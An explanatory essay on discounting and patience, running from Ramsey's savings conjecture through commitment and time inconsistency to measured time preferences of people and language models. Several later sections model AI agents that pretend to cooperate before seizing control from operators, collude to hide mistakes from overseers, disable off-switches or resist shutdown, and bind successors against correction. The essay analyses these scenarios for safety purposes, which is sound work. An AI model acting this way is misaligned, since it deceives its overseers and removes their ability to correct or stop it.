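*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) ends with a conjecture about families that live forever and differ in their patience. Families with a discount rate below the interest rate keep saving, while those with a discount rate above it keep spending and borrowing. Society would therefore settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Bliss here is the level of income beyond which Ramsey assumed more money adds no enjoyment.

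Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this without the ceiling on useful income. In his model, households earn wages and can't borrow against future wages. Suppose three households have discount rates of 2, 3 and 5 percent.

1. While capital earns 4 percent, the first two households save and the third runs down its savings.
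2. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Once it drops below 3 percent, the second household also starts to spend its capital.
3. The return eventually settles at 2 percent, where the first household has no reason to save more or less. It now owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages.

The proof holds for a gap of any size. A household with a discount rate of 2.1 percent would also lose its capital, but it would take longer.

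If two agents live entirely off their investments, earn the same return and have logarithmic utility, each reinvests a share of its wealth equal to its discount factor, γ, at every step. When one has γ = 0.99 and the other γ = 0.9, the patient agent's wealth grows by 10 percent per step relative to the other's. Starting with 1 percent of their combined wealth, the patient agent owns more than half after 49 steps and more than 99 percent after 97. Against an agent with γ = 0.98, it would need 453 steps to own more than half.

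### Patience and accuracy in markets

Patience isn't enough if an agent keeps making bad bets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) studies which traders keep a share of consumption in the long run. In complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, regardless of attitudes to risk.

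*The Market Organism* (2006), also by Blume and Easley, combines the two in a survival index. It equals the natural logarithm of γ minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. If an event has probability p and the trader thinks it has probability q, the penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)). Every trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Take an event that happens half the time:

| Trader | γ | Believed chance of the event | Penalty | Survival index |
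|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but less patient | 0.95 | 50% | 0 | −0.051 |
| Patient and slightly wrong | 0.99 | 60% | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| Patient and badly wrong | 0.99 | 70% | 0.087 | −0.097 |

The second trader ends up with everything. If total resources stay constant, market prices then imply a 60 percent chance of the event, even though a trader with perfectly accurate beliefs started in the market. Selection for patience can therefore favor traders with less accurate beliefs.

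Blume and Easley also assume that total resources are bounded, and warn that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. Under the Ramsey rule, an agent with δ = 1 percent and η = 2 needs a return of about 21 percent for its consumption to keep pace with an economy that grows by 10 percent a year, while an agent with δ = 5 percent and η = 1 needs only 15 percent. The second agent is less patient but will save more, because an extra unit of consumption loses less of its value as the agent gets richer. Rapid growth could therefore favour agents whose desire for more consumption fades slowly over agents that care more about the future.

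### What keeps ownership spread out

Several features of real economies stop the most patient from owning everything.

- **Progressive taxes.** Suppose capital earns 6 percent. A household with a discount rate of 2 percent stops accumulating when the tax on its last dollar of capital income reaches 67 percent, and one with a discount rate of 5 percent stops at 17 percent. Both can then hold on to some capital indefinitely, if the richer one faces the higher tax rate.
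- **Finite lives.** Ramsey also considered people who start work with nothing, care nothing for heirs and spend their savings on an annuity. Even the most patient then use up their capital before they die, so no fortune grows for centuries.
- **New arrivals.** Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a stream of newcomers who own nothing at first. Depending on the economy, either the most patient own all the capital or others hold some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can shift the economy from the first outcome to the second.
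- **Incomplete markets.** People who can't insure against losing their income may save for emergencies even if they are impatient. Blume and Easley find that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and that the market may no longer favour accurate beliefs.
- **Insecure property.** Saving doesn't help an owner who loses the savings to war, theft or confiscation. If only large fortunes are at risk, the most patient owners stop gaining on everyone else.

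Insecure property could also make a patient agent more dangerous, because such an agent has the most to gain from securing its holdings. Similarly, a patient agent facing a hazard would give up the most to reduce it.

### Who would own automated capital?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, applies this reasoning to an economy in which machines can do all the work. Trammell and Patel argue that saving by the rich partly corrects itself at present. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Once robots can use the hammers, they argue, this correction fails and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

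Trammell and Patel expect ownership to pass to those who start out richest, save the most, take close to the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Even if everyone saved the same share and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. (It is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person receives all of it.) The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

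Impatient investors needn't become poor in this economy, as long as the return on capital stays high. At a return of 20 percent a year, the investor with γ = 0.9 still increases its wealth by 8 percent a year, while the one with γ = 0.99 increases its wealth by almost 19 percent. The impatient investor's wealth doubles every nine years, but its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

The essay's main remedy is a progressive tax on capital, which would need international agreement because owners can easily move capital abroad. Another is a minimum spending rate, like the rule that American foundations spend 5 percent of their assets a year, though that rate would hardly restrain them if returns were many times higher. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticizes the argument for combining several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and who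 actually pays a tax.

A reader's comment on the essay objects that AIs, rather than the descendants of today's rich, may end up owning the capital, because they will understand new forms of it better than people do. Selection could then act on the agents themselves, but only if they kept what they earned, decided how much to reinvest, and ran long enough for small differences to compound. An agent that hands its earnings to its operators accumulates nothing, whatever its γ. Operators could also limit selection by capping an agent's holdings or making its budget expire.

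Even where the conditions hold, competition selects for agents that save, whether or not patience is their motive. A myopic agent that earns an immediate reward for each dollar it reinvests could accumulate as many resources as a patient one. It would not necessarily have a reason to protect them from a later shutdown, though its owners might well have one.

### When patience sustains cooperation

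Patience can also make agents more likely to cooperate. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each time they both choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 3 units each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, each agent does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. An agent that always cooperates gets a total of 3/(1−γ). One that cheats immediately gets 5 now and 1 at every later step, for a total of 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1−γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 units and cheating 14.

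Milder punishments require more patience. If the victim retaliates for only two steps before forgiving, γ has to be at least 0.62. Slow detection raises the required patience even more, because the cheater collects 5 units at each step until the other agent notices.

| Steps of cheating before retaliation begins | Lowest γ at which permanent retaliation deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
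| 100 | 0.993 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore cooperate if others noticed cheating immediately, but not if they took ten steps to notice. Trammell and Patel tentatively hope that AI will make international agreements easier to enforce by detecting violations sooner and making threats of punishment more credible. Faster detection would let less patient parties keep to an agreement.

A known end date undermines cooperation. Neither agent has anything to lose by cheating at the last step, so both will cheat there regardless, and the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating at the step before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Cooperation is still possible when the end is uncertain, but if the relationship has a chance h of ending after each step, it requires γ(1−h) to be at least 0.5. A fixed end date removes an agent's incentive to avoid a later shutdown, but it could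 also remove its incentive to behave well towards others.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each agent expects the other always to cheat, both will cheat at any γ. Cooperation can also be bad for everyone else. Two agents that benefit from hiding each other's mistakes from their overseers are in the same kind of repeated game, and patience would help them keep cooperating.

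### Waiting until retaliation no longer works

The threat of retaliation also fails if one side becomes strong enough to ignore it. Suppose an agent earns 3 units per step by cooperating with its operators, and can make one attempt to seize control. Success would bring 5 units per step from then on, and failure only 1. The attempt has a 60 percent chance of success today, but a 95 percent chance in twenty steps, when the agent will have more resources. The table gives the average reward per step, with later steps discounted.

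| γ | Always cooperate | Try today | Cooperate for twenty steps, then try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The agent with γ = 0.9 makes its attempt immediately, and the operators have a 40 percent chance of stopping it. The agent with γ = 0.99 behaves perfectly for twenty steps and then makes an attempt that will almost certainly succeed. During those twenty steps, its record is the same as that of an agent that will always cooperate.

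In this example, patience affects when the agent tries but not whether an attempt is worthwhile. At any γ above zero, an attempt beats cooperation only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If the agent also had to lose a lot of reward up front, patience would affect this decision too. Operators could remove the incentive by keeping the chance of success at or below 50 percent, or by making cooperation more rewarding. If cooperation yielded 4.9 units of reward per step, even a 95 percent chance of success wouldn't be enough.

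Operators who foresee the attempt might shut the agent down today, while they still can. The agent would then gain from a binding promise never to try, since 3 units per step is better than nothing. Trammell and Patel note that AI agents may be able to commit to a policy much more easily than people can. But the promise helps only if the operators can verify it and the agent can't undo it after becoming stronger.

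## Time inconsistency and the wish to bind one's later self

A powerful agent might bind itself so that other people will trust its promises, or because it doesn't trust its own later choices. Some ways of discounting lead an agent to make a plan today and abandon it tomorrow, even though it has learned nothing new. An agent that foresees this can gain by removing the later choice. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which kinds of discounting cause the problem.

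### Why exponential discounting keeps plans stable

Suppose that in 1956 a person decides how to divide some spending between 1957 and 1958. Let λ(s) be the weight the person gives to satisfaction s years ahead, with λ(0) = 1.

1. In 1956, the weight on 1958 relative to 1957 is λ(2)/λ(1).
2. In 1957, the same comparison is between next year and now, so the relative weight is λ(1)/λ(0).
3. The person keeps to the plan, whatever the choice, only if these two ratios are equal.
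4. The same must hold for every pair of neighbouring years, so each extra year of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. If that number is γ, then λ(s) = γˢ, which is exponential discounting.

The result applies to weights that depend only on delay. Strotz distinguishes these from weights that depend on the calendar, using the example of champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is the drinker's birthday, its importance stays the same as it approaches, but if it matters more just because it is near, the drinker's plans for that day can change.

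### The β–δ model

The simplest model of unstable plans adds one number to exponential discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe generations that favour themselves over their descendants, and David Laibson applied it in 1997 to one person's saving. The weights on now and the following steps are

1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is a discount factor, like γ, not the rate of pure time preference in the Ramsey rule. The parameter β lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. With β = 1 the model is ordinary exponential discounting.

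An agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 is considering a task that would lower its utility by 6 tomorrow and raise it by 8 the day after. Today both changes lie in the future, so the agent values the task at 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2 and plans to do it. Tomorrow the loss is immediate and counts in full, so the agent values the task at 0.6 × 8 − 6 = −1.2 and doesn't do it.

A naive agent expects to follow its plan. If the task is available every day, it compares −1.2 for starting now with +1.2 for starting tomorrow, and postpones the task forever. A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal. It would give up as much as 1.2 units today to guarantee that the task gets done. It could also arrange a fine of more than 1.2 units for skipping the task tomorrow, and the later agent would do the task to avoid the fine.

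In field studies, some people accept restrictions on their own later choices. Strotz did too, taking a university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant losing interest. Strotz called this strategy precommitment. Someone who cannot precommit can still choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning.

Naive and sophisticated agents can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent with the same β and δ has 220 units to spend over three days, and its satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what it spends. On the first day it spends 100 and would like to spend 60 on each of the other two. On the second day it spends 75, leaving 45 for the third. Pollak showed in 1968 that with logarithmic satisfaction the naive and the sophisticated agent spend the same amounts. Only the sophisticated one would pay, up to about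 3.8 units, for an account that releases 60 on each of the last two days. An experimenter could therefore learn more about which kind an agent is by offering it a way to bind itself than by watching how it spends.

The same conflict arises over choices that an agent can make only once. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) considers a smoker who can either quit, which is harder at some times than at others, or keep smoking and die painfully. Unless the smoker discounts exponentially, the conditions under which they plan to quit generally differ from those under which they would later choose to. A sophisticated smoker looks for a rule for quitting that no later self would want to break. An agent with a single chance to disable its off-switch faces a problem of the same form.

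Strotz thought that uncertainty was the main reason people don't bind themselves more often. In the task example, suppose there is a chance p that the task will turn out tomorrow to have no benefit. A binding commitment is then worth 1.2 × (1 − p) − 3.6 × p today, which is negative when p is above 25 percent. Because of this option value, an agent that expects to learn a lot has less reason to lock in its plans.

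### Groups that average their members' patience

A group can have unstable plans even if all its members have stable ones. Suppose two people, one with γ = 0.5 and the other with γ = 0.9, share whatever they receive and choose by averaging their valuations. They can have 10 units at the next step or 14 units the step after.

| | 10 units, the earlier option | 14 units, the later option | Choice |
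|---|---|---|---|
| Average value today | 7.0 | 7.4 | Wait for 14 |
| Average value one step later | 10 | 9.8 | Take 10 |

At both times, the impatient member prefers the 10 units and the patient member prefers the 14. Their average preference changes because the impatient member's objection to waiting has little effect on it while both payments are still some way off.

Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if people differ at all in their discount factors and must share one stream of consumption, every method of combining their utilities, not just simple averaging, is time-inconsistent unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one person decide. They also showed that voting can produce cycles, so it doesn't give the group a stable ranking of plans either.

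The two people could keep their plans stable by fixing the weights at their first-day values, but after ten steps the impatient member would have only 0.3 percent of the weight. A developer who trains a model on the averaged judgements of many users faces the same choice. Treating the users' impatience equally at every step can produce a model that abandons its plans, even though none of the users would. If the developer keeps the average stable instead, the most patient users gradually gain control.

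### Britain's declining schedule

British officials apply lower discount rates to benefits in the distant future. *The Green Book* (2013), HM Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, gives the rates. The Treasury revised the manual on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. The table compares the previous schedule, as HM Treasury describes it, with the one that Freeman and Groom recommended for standard projects.

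| Years after the appraisal | Previous rate | Freeman and Groom's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Later | Outside the calculation | Separate analysis of welfare |

According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The university's announcement mentions the cut to 3 percent and unspecified "other amendments", so the later steps in the proposal may not all be in force.

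Each rate applies to a particular delay, so officials who keep to the same schedule can still reverse a decision as time passes. Suppose that in 2026 they consider a flood barrier that would cost £100 million in 2057 and bring benefits worth £225 million in 2087. Under the proposed schedule, they discount the thirty years between the cost and the benefits at 2.5 percent. The benefits are worth £107 million as of 2057, which exceeds the cost, so they approve the barrier. If they appraise it again in 2057 with the same schedule, they discount the same thirty years at 3 percent. The benefits are now worth only £93 million, so they reject it.

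Whether this is a mistake depends on why the rates fall. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption since 1830 were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Their case for falling rates rests on uncertainty about whether the economy will enter a long period of slower growth, which follows the same logic as Weitzman's argument for averaging discount factors. By 2057 officials will know more about growth. If it has slowed, the rate for the first thirty years should be lower by then, and the barrier may still pass. If growth has held up, cancelling the barrier is a reasonable response to what officials have learned.

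Under the Ramsey rule with their value of η, a fall in expected growth from 1.5 to 1 percent would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 points, which is most of the 0.75-point decline in the schedule. The government has agreed to review the rate every five years. These reviews will keep policy consistent if they adjust the rate to reflect how growth has changed. If they restart the same schedule from a new date, officials will keep approving distant projects that their successors reject.

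### Policy-makers who gain by tying their hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that plans can also be unstable when discounting isn't the cause. In one of their examples, a government wants no one to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't protect any houses there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy, and people build because they foresee this.

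Suppose living on the plain is worth 3 units to the settlers, a flood would do them 8 units of damage and a dam costs taxpayers 5. Once the settlers have built houses there, the dam cuts the total loss from 5 to 2, so the government builds it. If a law made the dam impossible, nobody would settle on the plain and the loss would be zero. The government would therefore give up as much as 2 units to lose the power to build dams there. It gains because other people respond to what they expect it to do, so exponential discounting would not remove this motive.

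Operators of AI systems could be in the government's position. They might announce that they will retire any agent that tampers with its off-switch, then find that an agent that has done so is still doing valuable work. If they would probably keep it running, the announcement would do little to deter an agent that predicts this. A rule that the operators could not override would be a better deterrent, though they would sometimes lose a useful system.

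Agents could have similar reasons to bind themselves. An agent that is known to give in to threats will attract more of them, so it might gain by making itself unable to give in. This motive remains even if a designer removes another motive for self-binding by choosing a stable form of discounting.

### How an artificial agent might bind its successors

Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who inherit an estate. Each year the eldest divides that year's income and then dies, leaving the next brother in charge. Because the current head knows that the next will have different priorities, he may put the estate into an irrevocable trust. For an AI agent, the brothers could represent its own later states, copies of it, or versions that replace it.

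An AI agent could also have more ways to bind its successors than a person has. Depending on its access, it might edit the instructions they receive, choose their training data, delete a tool they would misuse, or start a process that nobody can stop. Most of these would bind the operators as well. If an agent locks a plan so that its successor can't drop it, a person who later finds a fault in the plan probably won't be able to drop it either. An agent that only wanted to stop itself from procrastinating could therefore become resistant to correction as a side effect.

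The danger depends partly on what kind of successor the agent would choose. An agent that discounts exponentially at γ = 0.9 has no reason to want a more patient successor, but an agent whose impatience falls with delay does. The earlier agent with two horizons gives 99 percent of the weight to γ = 0.9 and 1 percent to γ = 0.999. It would give up at most 18.9 units to avoid being shut down at the next step. If it doesn't change itself, the same limit will apply at step 100.

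But the patient part accounts for nearly all the value the agent now places on rewards around step 100. The agent would therefore like its successor at step 100 to give 99.7 percent of the weight to γ = 0.999. That successor would give up about 996 units to avoid being shut down at the following step. Suppose the agent expects that avoiding shutdown at that point will take 20 units, and knows that an unmodified successor would refuse to give them up. The agent would then give up as much as 8.9 units today to make sure that its successor accepts.

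An agent can be fairly impatient in everything it does itself and still have reason to build a very patient successor. Measuring the agent's own willingness to resist shutdown would not reveal this incentive. A safety case that relies on the agent's impatience would also have to show that the agent can't change what runs after it, or wouldn't want to.

Naive agents have no incentive to bind their later selves, because they don't expect to disagree with them. But an agent that becomes better at predicting behaviour in general will probably become better at predicting its own. Tests on a naive model might then be weak evidence of how a more capable model with the same discounting would behave.

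### End dates, moving windows and one-step myopia

Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They give each agent a separate list of weights for each age. The agent's plans are stable if the list at every later age is a multiple of the first list over the steps that remain, because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change its choices. The table shows two agents that each care about three steps on the first day.

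| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date, weights at step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed end date, weights at step 1 | past | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving window, weights at step 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving window, weights at step 1 | past | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent with a fixed end date passes the test. The agent with a moving window fails, because at step 1 it starts to care about step 3. (The old limit of 125 years on British appraisals was also a moving window, since each new appraisal looked a little further ahead.)

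An agent with stable plans can still have a long horizon. Hutter's agent, which always looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, is also time-consistent, because the weight on each time step is fixed in advance. It will become steadily more patient and has no incentive to prevent this.

In the original switch-off example, the agent with a moving window of eight steps leaves the switch alone at first, then gives up five units to disable it at step 8. At step 2, it would count doing so later as a pure loss, because the benefits are still outside its window.

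If this agent is naive, it could honestly tell its operators at step 2 that it will leave the switch alone, and be wrong. If it is sophisticated, it would give up as much as five units at step 2 to prevent itself from disabling the switch later. Self-binding would help the operators here, because this agent wants its successor to have a fixed end date. With the present-biased agent, self-binding can work against the operators. Suppose β = 0.6, δ = 0.9, and disabling the switch would use up seven units. One step before the switch-off, the agent would leave the switch alone, because surviving is worth only 5.4 units to it. Two steps before the switch-off, it would give up as much as 1.1 units to force its later self to disable the switch.

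| Design | Are its plans stable? | The successor it would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, any γ between 0 and 1 | Yes | One with the same γ |
| Fixed end date | Yes | One with the same end date |
| One-step myopia | Yes | No preference |
| Moving window | Generally not | One with a fixed end date |
| β–δ, with β between 0 and 1 | No | Exponential, with γ = δ |
| Mixture of a low and a high γ | No | One increasingly dominated by the high γ |

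Strict one-step myopia is exponential discounting with γ = 0. The agent gives no weight to anything its successors do or receive, so it never gives up reward to bind them. Adding one step of foresight is enough to change this. If each step is a day, an agent that weighs today and tomorrow equally and ignores everything later would give up as much as one unit of reward today to prevent a task that loses 1 unit tomorrow and gains 2 the day after. Tomorrow it will want to do the task, because the gain will then be only one day away.

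A somewhat impatient agent can have a stronger motive to bind its later self than one that is extremely impatient or not impatient at all. In the β–δ model with δ = 1, suppose a task takes some amount of effort tomorrow and yields a benefit of 8 the day after, measured in the same units. If the effort is between 8β and 8, the agent plans today to do the task but decides against it tomorrow. Across all possible effort levels, the most it would give up today to prevent this reversal is 8β(1 − β), which is zero when β is 0 or 1 and largest when β is 1/2.

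| β | Most the agent would give up today to bind itself |
|---|---|
| 0 (one-step myopia) | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 1 (no present bias) | 0 |

When β is low, the agent hardly cares about the result of its frequent disagreements with its successor, and as β rises it cares more but comes to disagree only rarely. The low figure at β = 0.98 fits a more general result of Lattimore and Hutter, who show that agents with nearly consistent discounting have little to regret when they later change plans. But these amounts grow in proportion to the stakes. At β = 0.98, an agent would give up to 157 units to bind itself over a task worth 8,000, so a slight inconsistency could still matter for an agent with a lot to gain.

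The exponential agent avoids conflict with its later self at any level of patience, but it may still resist shutdown if it loses little enough by doing so. A fixed end date avoids both problems for events after the date, provided the operators are careful about renewing it. Suppose an agent's end date is step 8, and at step 4 the operators move it to step 12. Before the change, the agent gives no weight to steps 9 through 12 and would expect its successor to spend resources on them, so it would have a reason to block the extension. If the operators wait until step 8 to set a new date, the old agent has no stake in what comes next, but it will also have done nothing to prepare for it.

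## Measured time preferences in people, markets and language models

The examples so far assigned each agent a way of discounting, but for a real person or AI system, an observer has to infer it from choices. Economists have tried to do this for people since the 1980s, and researchers now ask language models many of the same questions. The estimates depend heavily on how the experimenter asks, and a model's answers may reflect its training text more than its own planning.

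### Choices between sums of money

The usual experiment offers people a smaller payment soon or a larger one later, such as $100 today or $110 in a year. If a person finds the two payments equally attractive, the experimenter concludes that the person requires a return of 10 percent a year for waiting. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) collected 222 publications for their review, *Measuring Time Preferences*, and more than 60 percent of them used this method.

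The required returns don't fit a single discount factor. People tend to require a higher rate for short waits than for long ones, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. They also require a higher rate on small sums than on large ones, and they discount a long delay more heavily if the experimenter divides it into shorter ones. Weights that depend only on the length of the delay can't explain these last two findings, because they would be the same for any sum and any division of the time.

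Cohen and colleagues doubt that such choices measure patience. A person who can borrow at 8 percent and wants to spend as much as possible today should still choose the $110 next year, because they can borrow $101.85 against it now. A very patient person should make the same choice. The choice reveals patience only if people can't borrow or save, or if they spend each payment on the day it arrives. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by offering something people consume on the spot, such as one spoonful of ice cream now or two later.

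Measured time preferences also predict little about people's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues report that, in almost all the studies they reviewed, these preferences explain less than 5 percent of the differences between people in economic behaviour that involves a trade-off over time. They expect better methods to raise this figure only modestly, because many other things affect these decisions.

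### Trials of commitment

Another approach is to offer people a way to restrict their own later choices and see who accepts. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, did this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They first surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and about 27 percent gave answers that were more impatient about the near future than the distant future. Such answers could reflect a self-control problem, uncertainty about later events or careless responses, but only a self-control problem gives someone a reason to want a restriction.

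The bank then offered 710 of the clients, chosen at random, an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or a balance they had set themselves. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account. Of the clients offered the restricted account, 202 (28.4 percent) opened one. Women who had given the more impatient answers about the near future were more likely to accept. The result for men was similar but statistically insignificant.

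After twelve months, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to the offer than in the control group. The proportional effect was large, but balances were small. The difference was 411 pesos, or about $8, averaged over everyone assigned to the offer, including those who turned the account down.

Mariana Carrera and colleagues showed in 2022 that accepting a restriction is weaker evidence of a self-control problem than it seems. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would cost them money if they exercised too rarely. Many accepted and went to the gym more often as a result. But many also accepted contracts that would cost them money if they exercised too often, and those who wanted one kind were more likely to want the other. Hardly anyone needs help exercising less, so some of the demand must have come from confusion about the contracts or errors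 in judging their value.

As the last section suggested, an experimenter could learn whether an agent foresees its own changes of plan by offering it a way to bind itself. Carrera and colleagues' result is a reason to also offer, as a control, restrictions that would be useless under any plausible form of discounting. If the agent accepts those too, its acceptance of the useful ones is weak evidence that it foresees a conflict.

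People with a self-control problem can also choose the wrong restriction. In a later Philippine trial with 913 participants, the economist Anett John let clients set their own instalment plan and penalty for missing payments. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 27 percent of those offered this product accepted it, compared with 42 percent of those offered one that only restricted withdrawals. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 percent of those who took the instalment product defaulted and lost money.

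John suggests that clients may have only partly understood their problem and so chose penalties too small to overcome it. This can happen in the β–δ model. In the earlier example, an agent with β = 0.6 skips a task that takes 6 units of effort tomorrow and brings 8 units of benefit the day after, unless the fine for skipping it is above 1.2 units. If the agent believes that its β is 0.7, it expects a fine of 0.5 to be enough. It then skips the task and pays the fine, which leaves it worse off than if it had set no fine.

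### House prices and expert opinion

In 2015 the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used house prices in Britain and Singapore to study how people value payments a century or more away, since no experiment can make people wait that long. Some buyers in these countries own a home forever (a freehold), and others own it for a fixed term of 99 to 999 years (a leasehold). The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold shows what buyers will pay now for all the rent after the lease runs out.

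Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found that homes with 100 years left on the lease sold for at least 10 percent less than freeholds. If buyers discount at a rate r and expect rents to grow at a rate g, the share of a freehold's value that comes after year 100 is about e^(−100(r−g)). For this share to be 10 percent, r − g has to be about 2.3 percent. If r − g were 5 percent, the share would be only 0.7 percent and the lease would barely lower the price. Allowing for growth in rents, they concluded that buyers discount housing income a century away at less than 2.6 percent a year.

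This is good evidence that a market can give substantial weight to events more than a hundred years off, but not that any buyer personally cares about them. Suppose a buyer who plans to sell in ten years is choosing between a freehold and a lease with 110 years left. By the time of the sale, the lease will have 100 years left and will sell for at least 10 percent less than the freehold, so even this buyer will pay more for the freehold today. The next buyer may reason in the same way.

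An artificial agent with a short horizon could be in the same position. If its reward depends partly on the market value of its holdings at the end of an episode, it has a reason to acquire assets that produce income long afterwards. A designer who relies on a fixed end date to limit an agent's interest in the future would therefore have to keep such valuations out of its reward.

Experts on discounting recommend rates close to those in the housing market. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 of them for a 2018 paper. The median recommendation for a risk-free public project was 2 percent a year, and more than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. Weitzman's earlier survey had asked economists for a single rate, but Drupp and colleagues also asked about its components. The median for pure time preference was 0.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero.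 Most experts didn't arrive at their recommended rate by applying the simple Ramsey rule to their own answers.

The British Treasury's matching figure of 0.5 percent is not entirely independent support, because Freeman and Groom, who reviewed the Treasury's rate, were also on Drupp's team.

In 2023 Frikk Nesje and the same colleagues published a comparable survey of philosophers and found that philosophers and economists largely agree on the path climate policy should take, but for different reasons. As in the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, one can't tell from a recommended policy how much weight its supporters give to impatience. These surveys also cover only what experts think governments should do. An expert who recommends a rate of 2 percent may be as likely as anyone to take $100 today over a larger sum later.

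### Do language models discount like people?

The first studies of language models reused the human experiments almost unchanged. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, presented several models with choices involving up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, in 217 settings. They fitted the hyperbolic formula, 1/(1 + kt). Every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do.

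Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the hyperbolic formula fits better than the exponential one. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model many times to choose between $1,000 now and some other amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The later amount varies from half the immediate one to thirty times as much.
2. For each delay, estimate the later amount at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. If this is $2,000, money at that delay has a weight of one half.
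3. Draw a curve through the weights and see which formula comes closer.

The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely, and the exponential curve fitted it poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better in models with greater general ability. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a payment five years away a weight of 1.6 percent, and one with k = 0.01 gives it 62 percent. How much weight a model gives the future depends on k, and on how it discounts delays much longer than the five years they tested.

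Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether changing the prompt changed the models' preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked a broad set of outcomes in nearly the same way in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long passages about software. These checks did not cover the discount curve. Models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve were left out, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

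Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, show how much such a filter can matter. They tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 on choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to six months. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later payment depended on its delay and on how much larger it was. A model that discounts at all should require a larger premium for a longer delay, but most of the models showed no such pattern. Qwen3-4B was estimated to require a smaller premium for a longer delay.

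Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first, although the size of the premiums differed. Tak and colleagues presented the options in both orders but used only one wording, so their result doesn't show whether even this model's discounting would hold if the options were worded differently. They also found that models which reason before answering obey the standard axioms of rational choice more closely in general, but this evidently doesn't guarantee orderly time preferences.

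### The same model, asked differently

Adding one sentence can change how patient a model appears. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and each model had to name the first choice at which it would wait for the later one. Because the task uses only one pair of dates, it gives a discount factor for one delay and can't distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting.

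The researchers then prompted each model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". The discount factors of DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted as instructed, over nearly the whole range the task can measure, from 0.62 to 0.95. Most of the other models barely responded, and GPT-4o's choices sometimes became less patient under the future-oriented prompt. Grok-3 gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and the smaller Llama model's answers varied widely even when the prompt stayed the same.

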